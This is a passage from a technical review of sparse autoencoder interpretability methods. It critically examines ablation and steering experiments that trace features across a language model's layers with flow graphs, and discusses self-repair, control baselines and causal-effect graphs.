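Laptev and colleagues also varied the rescaling coefficient $r$ for all of a target's active predecessors at once. Values above 1, which boost the predecessors, had the most effect on targets with a residual predecessor and at least one module predecessor. Negative values, which reverse the predecessors' directions in the stream, had the most effect on targets with only a residual predecessor.

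As $r$ fell below 1, the activation change grew nonlinearly. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that alternative causal pathways still carry the information. But a threshold produces a nonlinear curve without any alternative pathway. In the toy example, the direct effect of rescaling $u$ gives

$$y(r) = 5 - 3.2\,(1 - r)$$

At $r = 0.5$, the pre-activation is 3.4 and the activation change is 0.32. At $r = 0.25$, they are 2.6 and 0.48. When $r$ falls to about 0.06, the pre-activation reaches the threshold of 2 and the activation change jumps from 0.6 to 1. Averaging over thousands of targets with different thresholds would turn these jumps into a smooth curve. Plotting the pre-activation instead of the activation would remove the effect of the threshold, so any remaining curvature would come from the modules.

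Negative values of $r$ can turn off a target that stays active after a plain ablation. Removing $m$ leaves $p$ at 3.2, but setting $r = -1$ subtracts 6 units along $m$ instead of 3 and brings $p$ down to 1.4. This doesn't show that $p$ needs $m$, because the intervention leaves −3 units along $m$ in the stream, which cancel part of $u$'s contribution.

Laptev and colleagues also measured how much weakening the predecessors raised the model's prediction loss. The loss rose more for targets with both residual and MLP predecessors than for targets with only a residual predecessor, which they took as a sign that the MLP block plays a critical role. However, weakening both kinds of predecessor changes at least two features instead of one, so the extra loss may simply reflect the larger intervention.

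### Controls for size and direction

The experiment has no control that removes an unrelated feature. The random choice comes from the target's five nearest matches, so the experiment compares similar directions with slightly less similar ones. A basic control would be to pick another feature that is active on the same token at the same position, subtract a vector of the same length along its decoder direction, and measure how often the target stops firing.

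Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, show why such a control matters. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, to study features that distinguish a language model from a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The features reappeared across training seeds, but in 100 paired ablations, removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than a random ablation of the same size. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) also found that comparisons between SAE interventions can change once experimenters control for strength.

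For MLP predecessors, the unrelated feature would be too weak a baseline. If it has a $w \cdot v$ of 0.05 and an activation of 4, removing it lowers the target by only 0.2. Removing the matched feature would lower the target much more, but this would only confirm that the matched feature overlaps with the target.

A stricter control would use an artificial direction $v^*$ of length 1, with the same overlap $w \cdot v^* = w \cdot v$ but a random component perpendicular to $w$. For an MLP predecessor, subtracting $av^*$ would have the same effect on the target as subtracting $av$, so the MLP test can't distinguish a real feature from an arbitrary vector with the right overlap. For a residual predecessor, the direct effects would also be identical, so any difference would come from how the attention and MLP blocks respond. If removing the real predecessor turned off more targets than removing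 the artificial one, that would be good evidence that the blocks use that particular feature.

An artificial direction could put the residual stream in a state that never occurs when the model runs normally, and the model's modules might then behave oddly. Taking the perpendicular part from differences between real activation vectors would reduce this problem.

### More than one hop

The experiment checks each link separately, but a lineage is a claim about the whole chain. Suppose an earlier feature helps cause feature 9592 at layer 23, which in turn helps cause feature 14548 at layer 24. The earlier feature may still not help cause 14548, because the part of 9592 that the earlier feature supplies may not be the part that 14548 depends on.

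One-hop rates don't determine the rate for a chain. If each hop succeeded half the time and the hops were independent, all five hops in a five-hop chain would succeed about 3% of the time. In practice the hops are probably correlated, since a concept that one direction carries at one layer is likely to depend on that direction at the next layer too. Finding the rate for a chain requires removing an early feature and following its descendants.

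Without any response from the modules, the residual stream would carry the gap forward unchanged. A feature $n$ layers later, with encoder direction $w_n$, would lose

$$a\,(w_n \cdot v)$$

The direct effect over many layers therefore depends on the overlap between the first and last features, not on the links in between. If the features drift independently at each hop, the overlap is still large after four hops with a cosine of 0.9 each, but after four hops at 0.5 each the direct effect is almost zero.

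This makes long chains a better test than single links. If the first and last features in a chain have nearly perpendicular directions, and removing the first still deactivates the last, the effect must have passed through the modules. That would support the idea that a flow graph can follow a concept as its representation changes. If the two features point the same way, deactivation shows mainly that no later layer restored what was removed.

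The particle physics graph has a stable stretch from layer 8 to layer 16 and a weak link at layer 7, so an experimenter could test both. The first run would remove the layer 8 feature and record the pre-activation of each successor through layer 16. The second would remove the layer 6 feature, which comes before the weak link, and record the same pre-activations. The flow graph predicts a large effect in the first run. If the second run also had a large effect at layer 16, that would suggest the link at layer 7 is more reliable than its cosine similarity indicates.

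### Self-repair

One reason to expect long lineages to fail this test is that language models often compensate when an experimenter removes one of their parts, an effect researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how important each layer was to the top prediction of a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. It used factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to the prediction straight through the residual stream. The total effect is how much the prediction changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and lets all later layers respond.

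For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though the removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Later layers were making up for part of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues traced how this happened in individual examples. When they replaced the output of the attention block at layer 18, the attention block at layer 20 contributed much more to the prediction than before, while most other attention blocks barely changed. Late MLP blocks also played a part, because they reduced the score of the top prediction less than they did in the intact model. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout doesn't explain the effect.

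A later study, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found self-repair for single attention heads as well as whole layers, and on ordinary training text as well as factual prompts. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its strength varied between heads. In one of the mechanisms, much of the repair came from a small number of MLP neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

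The deactivation test by Laptev and colleagues is unlikely to detect such compensation, because it measures the target within a single layer, and in the example from McGrath and colleagues the repair came two layers after the damage. A predecessor could therefore pass this one-hop test and still have no lasting influence on its distant successors.

Neither self-repair study measured SAE features, though. Both removed whole layers or attention heads and looked mainly at the model's predictions. McGrath and colleagues say the later attention layer may replace the missing features as well as the missing contribution to the prediction, and that separating the two would take more detailed experiments with multiple ablations. In a flow graph, the descendants of the removed feature will start firing again if the model restores the missing features, but they could stay off if it restores only its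 prediction by another route, even though the text comes out the same.

### Compensation without a reaction

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair occurs because some later components always counteract an earlier one, and ablating the earlier component only removes what they were counteracting. On this account, the model does not detect damage and react to it, as the term "self-repair" suggests.

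They asked four language models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then changed the core's signal in steps, from its normal value through neutral to the value it would have for the opposite answer, and measured how much other components contributed to the answer at each step.

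A component that reacts to damage should stay at its usual level until the signal is nearly gone and then rise, while one with a constant opposing effect should change linearly as the signal shrinks. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions and found a reliable linear response in 68, of which 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each direction's response range.

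The proportions may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output vocabulary included words about truth or falsehood. They also studied only one task, at one token position. But the straight lines are fairly strong evidence that, at least in this task, compensation comes from connections that are always active.

The weights partly predicted the strength of these connections. The cosine between the direction the core writes and the direction a later component reads had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of that component's response. This cosine is close to the product $w \cdot v$ in the derivation above. It predicts how strongly two components interact but not whether the later one supports or opposes the earlier one. It also predicted the later component's ordinary effect on the answer about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

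A flow graph would tend to omit such opposing components, because matching by the highest cosine discards negative values. It can therefore show the features that carry a concept forward without showing the components that limit how long a disturbance lasts.

A small model, again a calculation and not a published result, shows what this could do to a lineage. Suppose the stream has 10 units along a direction at every layer. Each layer's modules erase 10% of whatever is there and add 1 unit from other sources, so the amount stays at 10. The SAE at every layer has a feature for this direction, with a threshold of 5. Every link in the lineage has a cosine of 1. Now remove all 10 units at one layer and let the model continue:

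| Layers after the removal | Units along the direction | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 2.7 | No |
| 5 | 4.1 | No |
| 7 | 5.2 | Yes |
| 10 | 6.5 | Yes |

By the one-hop test, this removal is a complete success, with an activation change of 1. The feature fires again seven layers later, although no module has changed its behaviour. The modules still add 1 unit per layer and have less to erase.

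## How well similarity predicts causal effect in other tests

The deactivation experiment started from similar features and then removed one of them. Some researchers have instead measured effects first and linked features only where they found an effect. Others have removed both members of a matched pair and compared the results. Some of this work follows features through a model's layers, as a lineage does. The rest compares dictionaries trained from different random seeds or uses toy models, so its numbers don't transfer directly to lineages.

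### Graphs built from ablations

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* links features across layers by removing each feature of each residual stream dictionary in turn, on a short text, and measuring how the features in the next layer's dictionary change. Each link's sign shows whether the earlier feature strengthens or suppresses the later one. The graphs keep only the largest links that join into paths.

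For the text "Copyright (C", the method produced four graphs. One was about being inside parentheses, two were about words starting with C, and one was about acronyms. Two features at layer 11 appeared in both a C-word graph and the acronym graph, with opposite signs.

To check these readings, the experimenter removed each whole path on a new prompt where its theme should matter. As a control, they removed feature 0 at each of the same layers. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the model's top prediction fell.

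| Path | Top prediction | Probability before | Fall, path removed | Fall, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| C-words, first | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, second | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Acronyms | "DI" | 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |

The parentheses and acronym paths pass this test easily, but the C-word paths fail because the control disrupted the top prediction just as much. Two stricter checks also failed. Keeping only the features in a path severely degraded the output, and removing paths on random web text had small, apparently random effects instead of none.

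Most of the paths stick to one theme, but this may be weak evidence for flow graphs because the direct effect of each removal, $a\,(w \cdot v)$, probably makes many of the strongest links join similar features. Subtracting this effect from each link would show which links depend on the attention and MLP blocks.

### Links between features that don't look alike

Removing a feature can change a later feature even when their directions are orthogonal. Suppose an earlier feature has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and an activation of 4. An MLP neuron reads that direction and writes half of that activation along $(0, 1, 0)$. A later feature that detects $(0, 1, 0)$ then has an activation of 2, and removing the earlier feature turns it off. The cosine between the two features' directions is 0, so a flow graph would not link them.

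Now suppose a second neuron writes −2 along $(0, 0, 1)$, where the stream has 3 units. A later feature that detects this direction with a threshold of 2 does not fire, because only 1 unit is left. Removing the earlier feature brings the value back to 3, and the later feature fires. An ablation graph would show a suppressing link, and the cosine would again be 0.

Cao and colleagues provide some evidence on how often a feature that strongly influences another is also similar to it in meaning. In addition to the matching rules described earlier, they tried matching each target to the feature with the largest estimated effect on it. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, their language model judged only 8.6% of these pairs similar in meaning, compared with 66.2% of the pairs with the highest decoder cosine. Between MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B, the order reversed, with 27.2% of the pairs chosen by effect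 judged similar and 20.4% of those chosen by cosine. The low GPT-2 figure may partly reflect strong, general features that affect almost everything.

The substitution test hardly distinguishes good matches from bad ones, even over several layers. From layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2, the model's prediction loss was 3.808 with chained matches and 3.810 with direct matches, even though the direct matches are more accurate.

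### Sparse feature circuits and the error term

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) measured effects on the model's output instead of on the next dictionary. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with dictionaries for its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. One of their tasks was choosing the verb form that agrees with a singular or plural subject.

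Let $m$ be a score for the output, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a feature's activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, the effect on the score is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

If the slope is 0.5 and the activation falls from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimates were accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too low, so Marks and colleagues used slopes at ten points between the two activations. They estimated the links between features in a similar way.

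The graph also had separate nodes for the SAE's reconstruction error. The errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. When all the errors were kept, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the verb tasks.

A flow graph has no nodes for the autoencoders' reconstruction errors. If part of a concept passes through those errors at some layer, the lineage can look complete even though that part is missing, or it can seem to break where the concept continues. The errors may be less harmful in the Gemma dictionaries than in these early Pythia dictionaries.

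The best evidence that these circuits identify features that matter is an experiment in which Marks and colleagues edited a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) later applied a modified version of the circuit-finding method to how models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

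### A lineage made of effects

A circuit for an output can leave out the earlier features that cause the ones it includes. One circuit from Marks and colleagues included a layer 3 feature that helps continue numbered lists, but no links into that feature. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) reran the method with that feature's activation as the score, which gives something close to a lineage of the feature based on causal effects.

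Layer 0 features detected particular numbers, layer 1 features detected sequences of numbers, and layer 2 features detected increasing sequences, and these led to the layer 3 feature. A feature for "3" and a feature for continuing a list mean different things, so there is little reason to expect their directions to match. A flow graph might well miss these links, although this is only one example and Mueller labelled the features by hand.

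Even if every link in a chain is a real causal effect, the first node may not affect the last. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller recommends treating each link as local unless everything passes through the middle node. The whole residual stream can be such a bottleneck, but a single SAE feature usually isn't. Graphs built from causal effects therefore need the same end-to-end test as flow graphs.

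Removing one feature at a time can also miss causes, because if either of two predecessors is enough to activate a target, removing one changes little. Mueller suggests also adding a feature where it is normally inactive, to see whether it can produce the effect by itself. This would be a useful addition to the deactivation experiment, in which many targets kept firing until every predecessor was removed. But Mueller notes that the effects of different causes in neural networks usually add together, so removing one cause normally has some measurable effect.

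### Predictions from the model's own weights

Weights can predict effects well if the calculation includes the matrices the model uses. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer, which determine which positions each head attends to. They picked features that should strongly affect a particular head, then ablated them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For comparison, they ablated another feature that was active at the same position and had the same decoder length.

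Features chosen for their effect on queries changed the head's attention more than their controls did in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test, and their typical effect was 43 to 2,161 times as large. Features chosen for their effect on keys did so in 88% to 98% of pairs, and their typical effect was 9 to 37 times as large.

This is evidence about depth, and it includes the kind of control that the deactivation experiment lacked. But it doesn't validate decoder cosine, because the prediction came from a different calculation. Liu and Deng also tested features with extreme predicted effects, using the texts that activate them most. Their method may be less reliable for ordinary features.

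### Matched features from different seeds

If two features are really the same, removing either one should change the model in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images. Li paired features one-to-one by decoder cosine, removed each member of a pair separately, and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the model's output:

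$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match only just passes if it reproduces the original change at half strength, or if it produces a change of the same size with a cosine of 0.875 to the original.

Li calls a match strong if its decoder and encoder cosines are both above 0.7. Each setting has 2,560 pairs. Li developed the test on the second setting in the table. That setting's last two figures follow from Li's counts of weak matches.

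| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 41% | 1,301 | 80% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

Outside the development setting, no weak match passed, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. High similarity is therefore nearly necessary here, but it is not sufficient, since 208 of the 512 strong matches at layer 6 failed.

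Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders around. All 640 of these pairs had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and none passed.

A stricter rule works much better. Li predicted a pass when the decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71, and was wrong for only 57 to 86 pairs per setting. Comparing what the two features add at the layer itself was better still, with 23 to 34 errors. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how well the activations agree across tokens and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes, the error at that layer is

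$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$. An error of 0.25 therefore requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87, even if the activations agree perfectly. At the flow graph's cosine cut-off of 0.5, the error is at least 0.75.

A link with a similarity of 0.5 can still be correct. Features from two seeds are supposed to be the same, but a predecessor only has to contribute to its successor, and the layer between them may add something new. Li's test is suited to links labeled "translated" in a flow graph, because the concept should pass through those unchanged. Researchers could remove the predecessor at one layer and the successor at the next, then compare the effects on the output.

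The improvement from layer 6 to layer 11 of DINOv2 is also hard to apply to lineages. At the same dictionary size, the pass rate rises from 12% to 41%, mostly because there are more strong matches. The dictionaries themselves probably explain more of this gap than the depth of the edit does, because the comparison at the edited layer already predicts most failures. Depth may still contribute, since an edit at layer 6 passes through more layers before the output, giving small differences more chance to grow. The layer 6 SAEs averaged 552 active features per token, the most of Li's three main settings. Balagansky and colleagues similarly suspected that uneven sparsity caused the poor matches in Gemma's early layers.

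### When the true features are known

A toy model allows a more direct check because the experimenter knows the true features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well. Bal then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors and matched each true feature to the decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it.

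In the better SAE, all 22 features matched an SAE feature with an absolute cosine above 0.90. Two of the matching SAE features, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired in 500 samples containing the feature they matched. The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned only one direction for each pair. Its encoder passes only positive values, so the SAE feature fired for one member of the pair and never for the other. The two failed matches had cosines of almost −1, and looked perfect only because the absolute value removed the sign.

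Ablating a feature that never fires does nothing, but its direction can still be useful for steering. Steering along one of these directions with the correct negative sign moved the intended output 310 times as much as the others. Bal's first version of the steering code always pushed in the positive direction, and a test of it on a feature with a negative match showed no effect.

This particular error wouldn't occur in a flow graph, because the graph keeps the sign of the cosine and uses the highest value. But the broader problem still applies, since a feature's decoder direction can be right even if the encoder never activates the feature. Some targets in the "From nowhere" group may have predecessors like this, which would fail an ablation test but could still work for steering.

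Bal's summary misleadingly reports that up to 77% of features with a match above 0.90 were inert, meaning that the match never fired. The figure comes from 17 of the 22 features in a deliberately poor SAE. Only about 11% of the features in that SAE had matches above 0.90, so most of the 17 were below that level. In a later run, 3 of the 18 features above 0.90 (17%) were inert. Among matches that did fire, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of the ablation effect's specificity was 0.86 in the better SAE but only 0.47 in the poor one.

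Bal also tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and 1 of those was inert, which is compatible with a true rate of inert matches anywhere from under 1% to 58%. One SAE feature was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This result is more useful for flow graphs because it suggests that a few such features could be linked to many unrelated lineages. Counting how many successors are linked to each predecessor would identify these features without running the model.

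### Predicting side effects in Gemma 2 2B

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict, before steering a feature, whether it would have a consistent effect across texts and how many other features it would disturb. Duan steered 300 features one at a time at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the model that Laptev and colleagues used, and measured changes in the model's output and in a set of features at layer 16.

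The predictions used measurements such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to others in the same dictionary, how often it fires with other features, and which output tokens it promotes. For the number of features disturbed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values on new features was 0.38. The correlation for consistency was 0.40 if effects in opposite directions counted against a feature, but only 0.03 if they didn't.

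Duan then chose 25 features predicted to steer cleanly and 25 predicted not to, and tested them on new texts. In Gemma, the first group disturbed about 4% fewer features relative to the size of its effect and was no more consistent than the second. The method worked better in Llama 3.1 8B, where the reduction was about 26%, and in GPT-2 Small, where the first group was both more consistent and less disruptive. The best single predictor in GPT-2 was crowding among decoder directions, but in Gemma it was the length of the encoder direction.

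The weak results in Gemma may be partly due to low steering strength. Duan added one unit of each direction, whereas Chalnev and colleagues found that, at the same layer, their London vector worked best at a strength of 100. Adding one unit will rarely move a feature at layer 16 across its threshold, so the effects of stronger steering might follow different patterns.

These results show that weights and activation statistics contain some information about effects four layers later, but don't test lineages. Duan compared directions within one dictionary and predicted how many features would move, while a flow graph predicts which ones will. The same experiment could test the graph's predictions by checking whether a steered feature's descendants at layer 16 move more than other features that are active equally often. As with ablation, the most informative descendants would be those whose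 directions have drifted far from the original feature's.

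## Steering a theme with all the features in a flow graph

Duan steered one feature at a time, whereas Laptev and colleagues used flow graphs to find related features at many layers and steered them together to keep Gemma 2 2B off a topic or push it towards one. Steering all the selected features up to a given layer suppressed a theme better than steering the starting features alone. It also promoted themes more strongly, though it sometimes made the text less coherent. The selected features are evidently useful for steering, but it is unclear whether the links between them add anything, because no experiment compared them with the same number of features chosen in another way.

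### Suppressing a scientific theme

The suppression experiment targeted a theme called "Scientific concepts and entities", which covers black holes, quantum mechanics and other advanced physics. Laptev and colleagues started from ten residual features with suitable Neuronpedia labels, one at layer 3 and nine between layers 18 and 24, including feature 14548 from the particle physics graph. They built flow graphs from these features across layers 0 to 25 and kept the features whose labels stayed on the theme. They continued searching until they considered the set satisfactory.

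The model then continued a single prompt, "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is", for up to 96 tokens. During generation, the selected features were rescaled by a coefficient $r$, as in the ablation tests.

Per-layer steering rescaled the features at one layer $l$. Cumulative steering rescaled the features at every layer from 0 to $l$. The baseline rescaled only the ten starting features.

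GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for how directly it related to the theme, which the paper calls the behavioural score. The total score for suppression is

$$(1 - \text{behavioural}) \times \text{coherence}$$

The formula makes sense only if both ratings run from 0 to 1, so Laptev and colleagues presumably divided them by 5. A text rated 1 for the theme and 4 for coherence would then score $(1 - 0.2) \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A text with no physics but a coherence rating of 2 would score 0.4.

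Cumulative steering gave the best results. Both methods beat the starting features across different values of $r$, and their results depended less on the choice of $r$. Stronger rescaling suppressed the theme better but worked best at earlier layers, while weaker rescaling worked about equally well at many layers. The paper describes stronger rescaling as a larger $r$, but values above 1 amplify a feature in its formula, so "larger" probably refers to a larger reduction.

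Laptev and colleagues suggest that removing a topic early may let later layers recover general linguistic information, which they connect to self-repair. Self-repair could also bring the topic back, so it doesn't clearly favour early suppression.

Any disturbance that pushed the model onto another subject could get a high total score. The coherence rating covers grammar and clarity, and the judge was not given the prompt, so a readable text about football would count as a complete success. The judge also rated two other themes in the same call: scientists and their achievements, and research methods. If those ratings fell as much as the main one, the intervention probably suppressed talk of science in general.

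The judge may also miss themes that are present. In their own experiments, Jørgensen and Hansen found steered texts on the right topic with a concept score of 0. A small group of Danish students also rated some aspects of the texts more generously than GPT-4o mini did. Such errors would affect all the methods, though, and wouldn't obviously favour cumulative steering.

A bigger concern is that the comparison uses each method's best score, which can mean the best of 26 layers. If all 26 were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best one would look about 0.1 better than it was. The ten starting features have fixed layers, so their baseline probably had fewer chances to benefit from luck. Generating new texts at the chosen layers would remove this advantage.

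### What repeated suppression does by itself

Cumulative steering might work better simply because it repeats the same edit. Suppose the stream holds 8 units along a direction that stays the same for three layers, and the SAE at each layer measures them correctly. Setting $r = 0.5$ at one layer leaves 4 units, while setting it at all three layers leaves 1 unit, the same as setting $r = 0.125$ at a single layer.

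Extreme values of $r$ don't compound in the same way. With $r = -1$, the first edit turns 8 units into −8. The next layer's feature doesn't fire on a negative value, so later edits have nothing to rescale. With a mild setting, repeated edits eventually remove most of the theme. This could explain why the results depended less on $r$.

Repeating the edit across layers also helps with concepts that return after being removed. In the toy model from the section on ablation, a feature fired again seven layers after its removal because other modules kept adding to its direction. Cumulative steering would remove it again at that point, but a single edit would not.

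Neither explanation requires a link between different features. A simple comparison would suppress the starting feature's own direction at every layer, without building a graph. If this worked as well as the flow graph, the benefit would come from repeating the suppression, but if the graph did better, it would be worth following the direction as it changes from layer to layer.

### Promoting a theme

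To promote a theme, Laptev and colleagues started from four layer 12 features that Chalnev and colleagues had already steered: anger and frustration, mental health, weddings, and religion. They reused these features so that their own choice wouldn't influence the results. Each graph extends to earlier and later layers as far as the 0.5 cut-off allows, from $l_{\text{start}}$ to $l_{\text{end}}$.

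They then added each feature's decoder direction to the stream at every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_i s_i v_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength for feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its decoder direction. Laptev and colleagues thought each feature should need less strength when they steered more of them, so they tried three ways of setting $s_i$ from an initial strength $s$. The constant rule uses $s$ at every layer. The exponential rule, for a feature at layer $l$, is

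$$s' = s\,e^{\alpha l}$$

with $\alpha = -0.05$. The linear rule moves in equal steps from $s$ at the first layer to a final value $s^*$ at the last:

$$s' = kl + b, \qquad k = \frac{s^* - s}{l_{\text{end}} - l_{\text{start}}}, \qquad b = s - k\,l_{\text{start}}$$

They set $s^* = 1$. They chose this value and $\alpha$ by reading a small batch of texts and balancing theme against coherence.

For example, suppose a lineage runs from layer 10 to layer 14 with one feature per layer, and $s = 5$. The linear rule has $k = (1 - 5)/4 = -1$ and $b = 5 + 10 = 15$.

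| Layer | Constant | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.03 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 2.88 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 2.74 |
| 13 | 5 | 2 | 2.61 |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 2.48 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 13.75 |

Steering only the layer 12 feature with the same $s$ and no decay would add 5 units. Each of the three cumulative rules adds at least 2.75 times as much.

The exponential strengths start at 3.03 instead of 5 because the formula counts layers from the start of the model, not the lineage. They decline slowly, by 18% over these five layers. Laptev and colleagues also used folding, which multiplies each decoder direction by its feature's threshold. If the threshold at layer 14 were more than 22% higher than at layer 10, folding would give the later feature the larger push despite the decline.

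The model continued the prompt "I think" for up to 36 tokens. GPT-4o mini again rated theme and coherence, and was instructed to count anything with an explainable connection to the theme, so a text in Latin could score highly for the history of Rome.

Cumulative steering usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. All four starting features came from layer 12, but steering sometimes worked best at a different layer. With the religion feature, the model sometimes wrote biblical text, and Laptev and colleagues note that earlier features in the graph were also related to the Bible. As with weddings, this outcome is unsurprising given the starting feature's label alone, which mentions faith and divine authority.

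A larger dose of steering would be expected to strengthen the theme and make the text less coherent, so the range of $s$ available to each method matters. If per-layer steering stopped at 5 units while cumulative steering could reach 25, the comparison would favour the cumulative method on theme and penalise it on coherence. Plotting coherence against theme for every strength would be more informative. If the cumulative curve were higher, the cumulative method would produce more coherent text for the same amount of theme.

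### The result at layer 5

Laptev and colleagues also ran a small trial in which they promoted the theme of research methodology and experimentation on the physics prompt. They started from ten features between layers 12 and 25, built the graphs, picked subgraphs by meaning and similarity score, and steered the selected features. The best result came at layer 5, which contained none of the starting features.

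This is probably the most interesting steering result for flow graphs, since the graphs led to useful features at a layer that the initial search had missed. But the experiment also steered more strongly at early layers. Per-layer steering used $s = 8$ and $\alpha = -0.05$, which gives a strength of 6.2 at layer 5 and 2.3 at layer 25, before any folding. Residual vectors are also shorter early in the model, so the same addition changes them more.

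Cumulative steering used $s = 3$ and $\alpha = -0.25$, so the strength falls from 3 at layer 0 to 0.86 at layer 5 and 0.15 at layer 12. With one feature per layer, the first six layers would supply 78% of the total strength and the last thirteen only about 4%. Extending the intervention beyond layer 12 would hardly change the text, whatever the later features represented.

Laptev and colleagues say they did not tune these settings properly and that another conclusion is possible. Repeating the trial with the steering strength scaled to the size of the residual stream at each layer would show whether layer 5 is special. Steering other layer 5 features with labels about experiments would also help, since a search of the labels could have found those features without a graph.

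### Many small edits or one large one

The paper's main argument for steering several layers is that suppressing a feature at one layer may require a large change, which can push the residual stream into a state the model rarely produces. If the experimenter knows which earlier features contribute to the target feature, reducing each one slightly might achieve the same result with less disruption.

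However, the residual stream accumulates edits, so small edits at several layers can add up to a large one. Suppose five layers each add 5 units, directions in neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the directions drift independently. If the modules don't respond to the edits, the total change after the fifth edit is about 23 units long, close to the 25 units that five identical directions would give.

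Spreading the change across layers could still help in two ways. The model's modules can process each small change before the next one arrives, and each edit uses a direction from the current layer's SAE. The published comparisons measure only the resulting text. An experimenter could test this explanation by comparing the five edits with a single edit of 23 units and measuring how far each moves the residual stream from its usual range.

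An experiment on images found that steering more layers can do harm. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to classify images better. Their method amplifies all the SAE features that are active for an image and adds the resulting difference to the image's vector. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

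| Layers steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.96% |
| 12 | 68.08% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.72% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.36% |

Steering only the last layer helped. Adding a second layer lost more than half of the gain, and adding a third made the model worse than with no steering. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the changes compound as they pass through the network and make the final vector harder to classify. They propose coordinating the edits across layers as future work.

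This isn't a direct test of coordinating edits with a flow graph, because the image method amplified whatever was active without linking features between layers. It also moves each image away from the average image. At settings that worked well for a related CLIP model, one edit roughly doubles an image's deviation from the average, so edits at three layers could easily overshoot. Smaller edits at each layer might have done better. Still, the experiment shows that editing more layers isn't automatically safer, and the loss of coherence in the promotion experiments suggests that language models can have the same problem.

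### Separating the links from the number of features

Three things besides the links could explain the steering results: the flow graphs added more features, people chose those features by their labels, and the added features were at different layers. Nine of the ten starting features for suppression were at layer 18 or later, so almost any graph would have added features from earlier layers, where a change has more layers left in which to affect the text.

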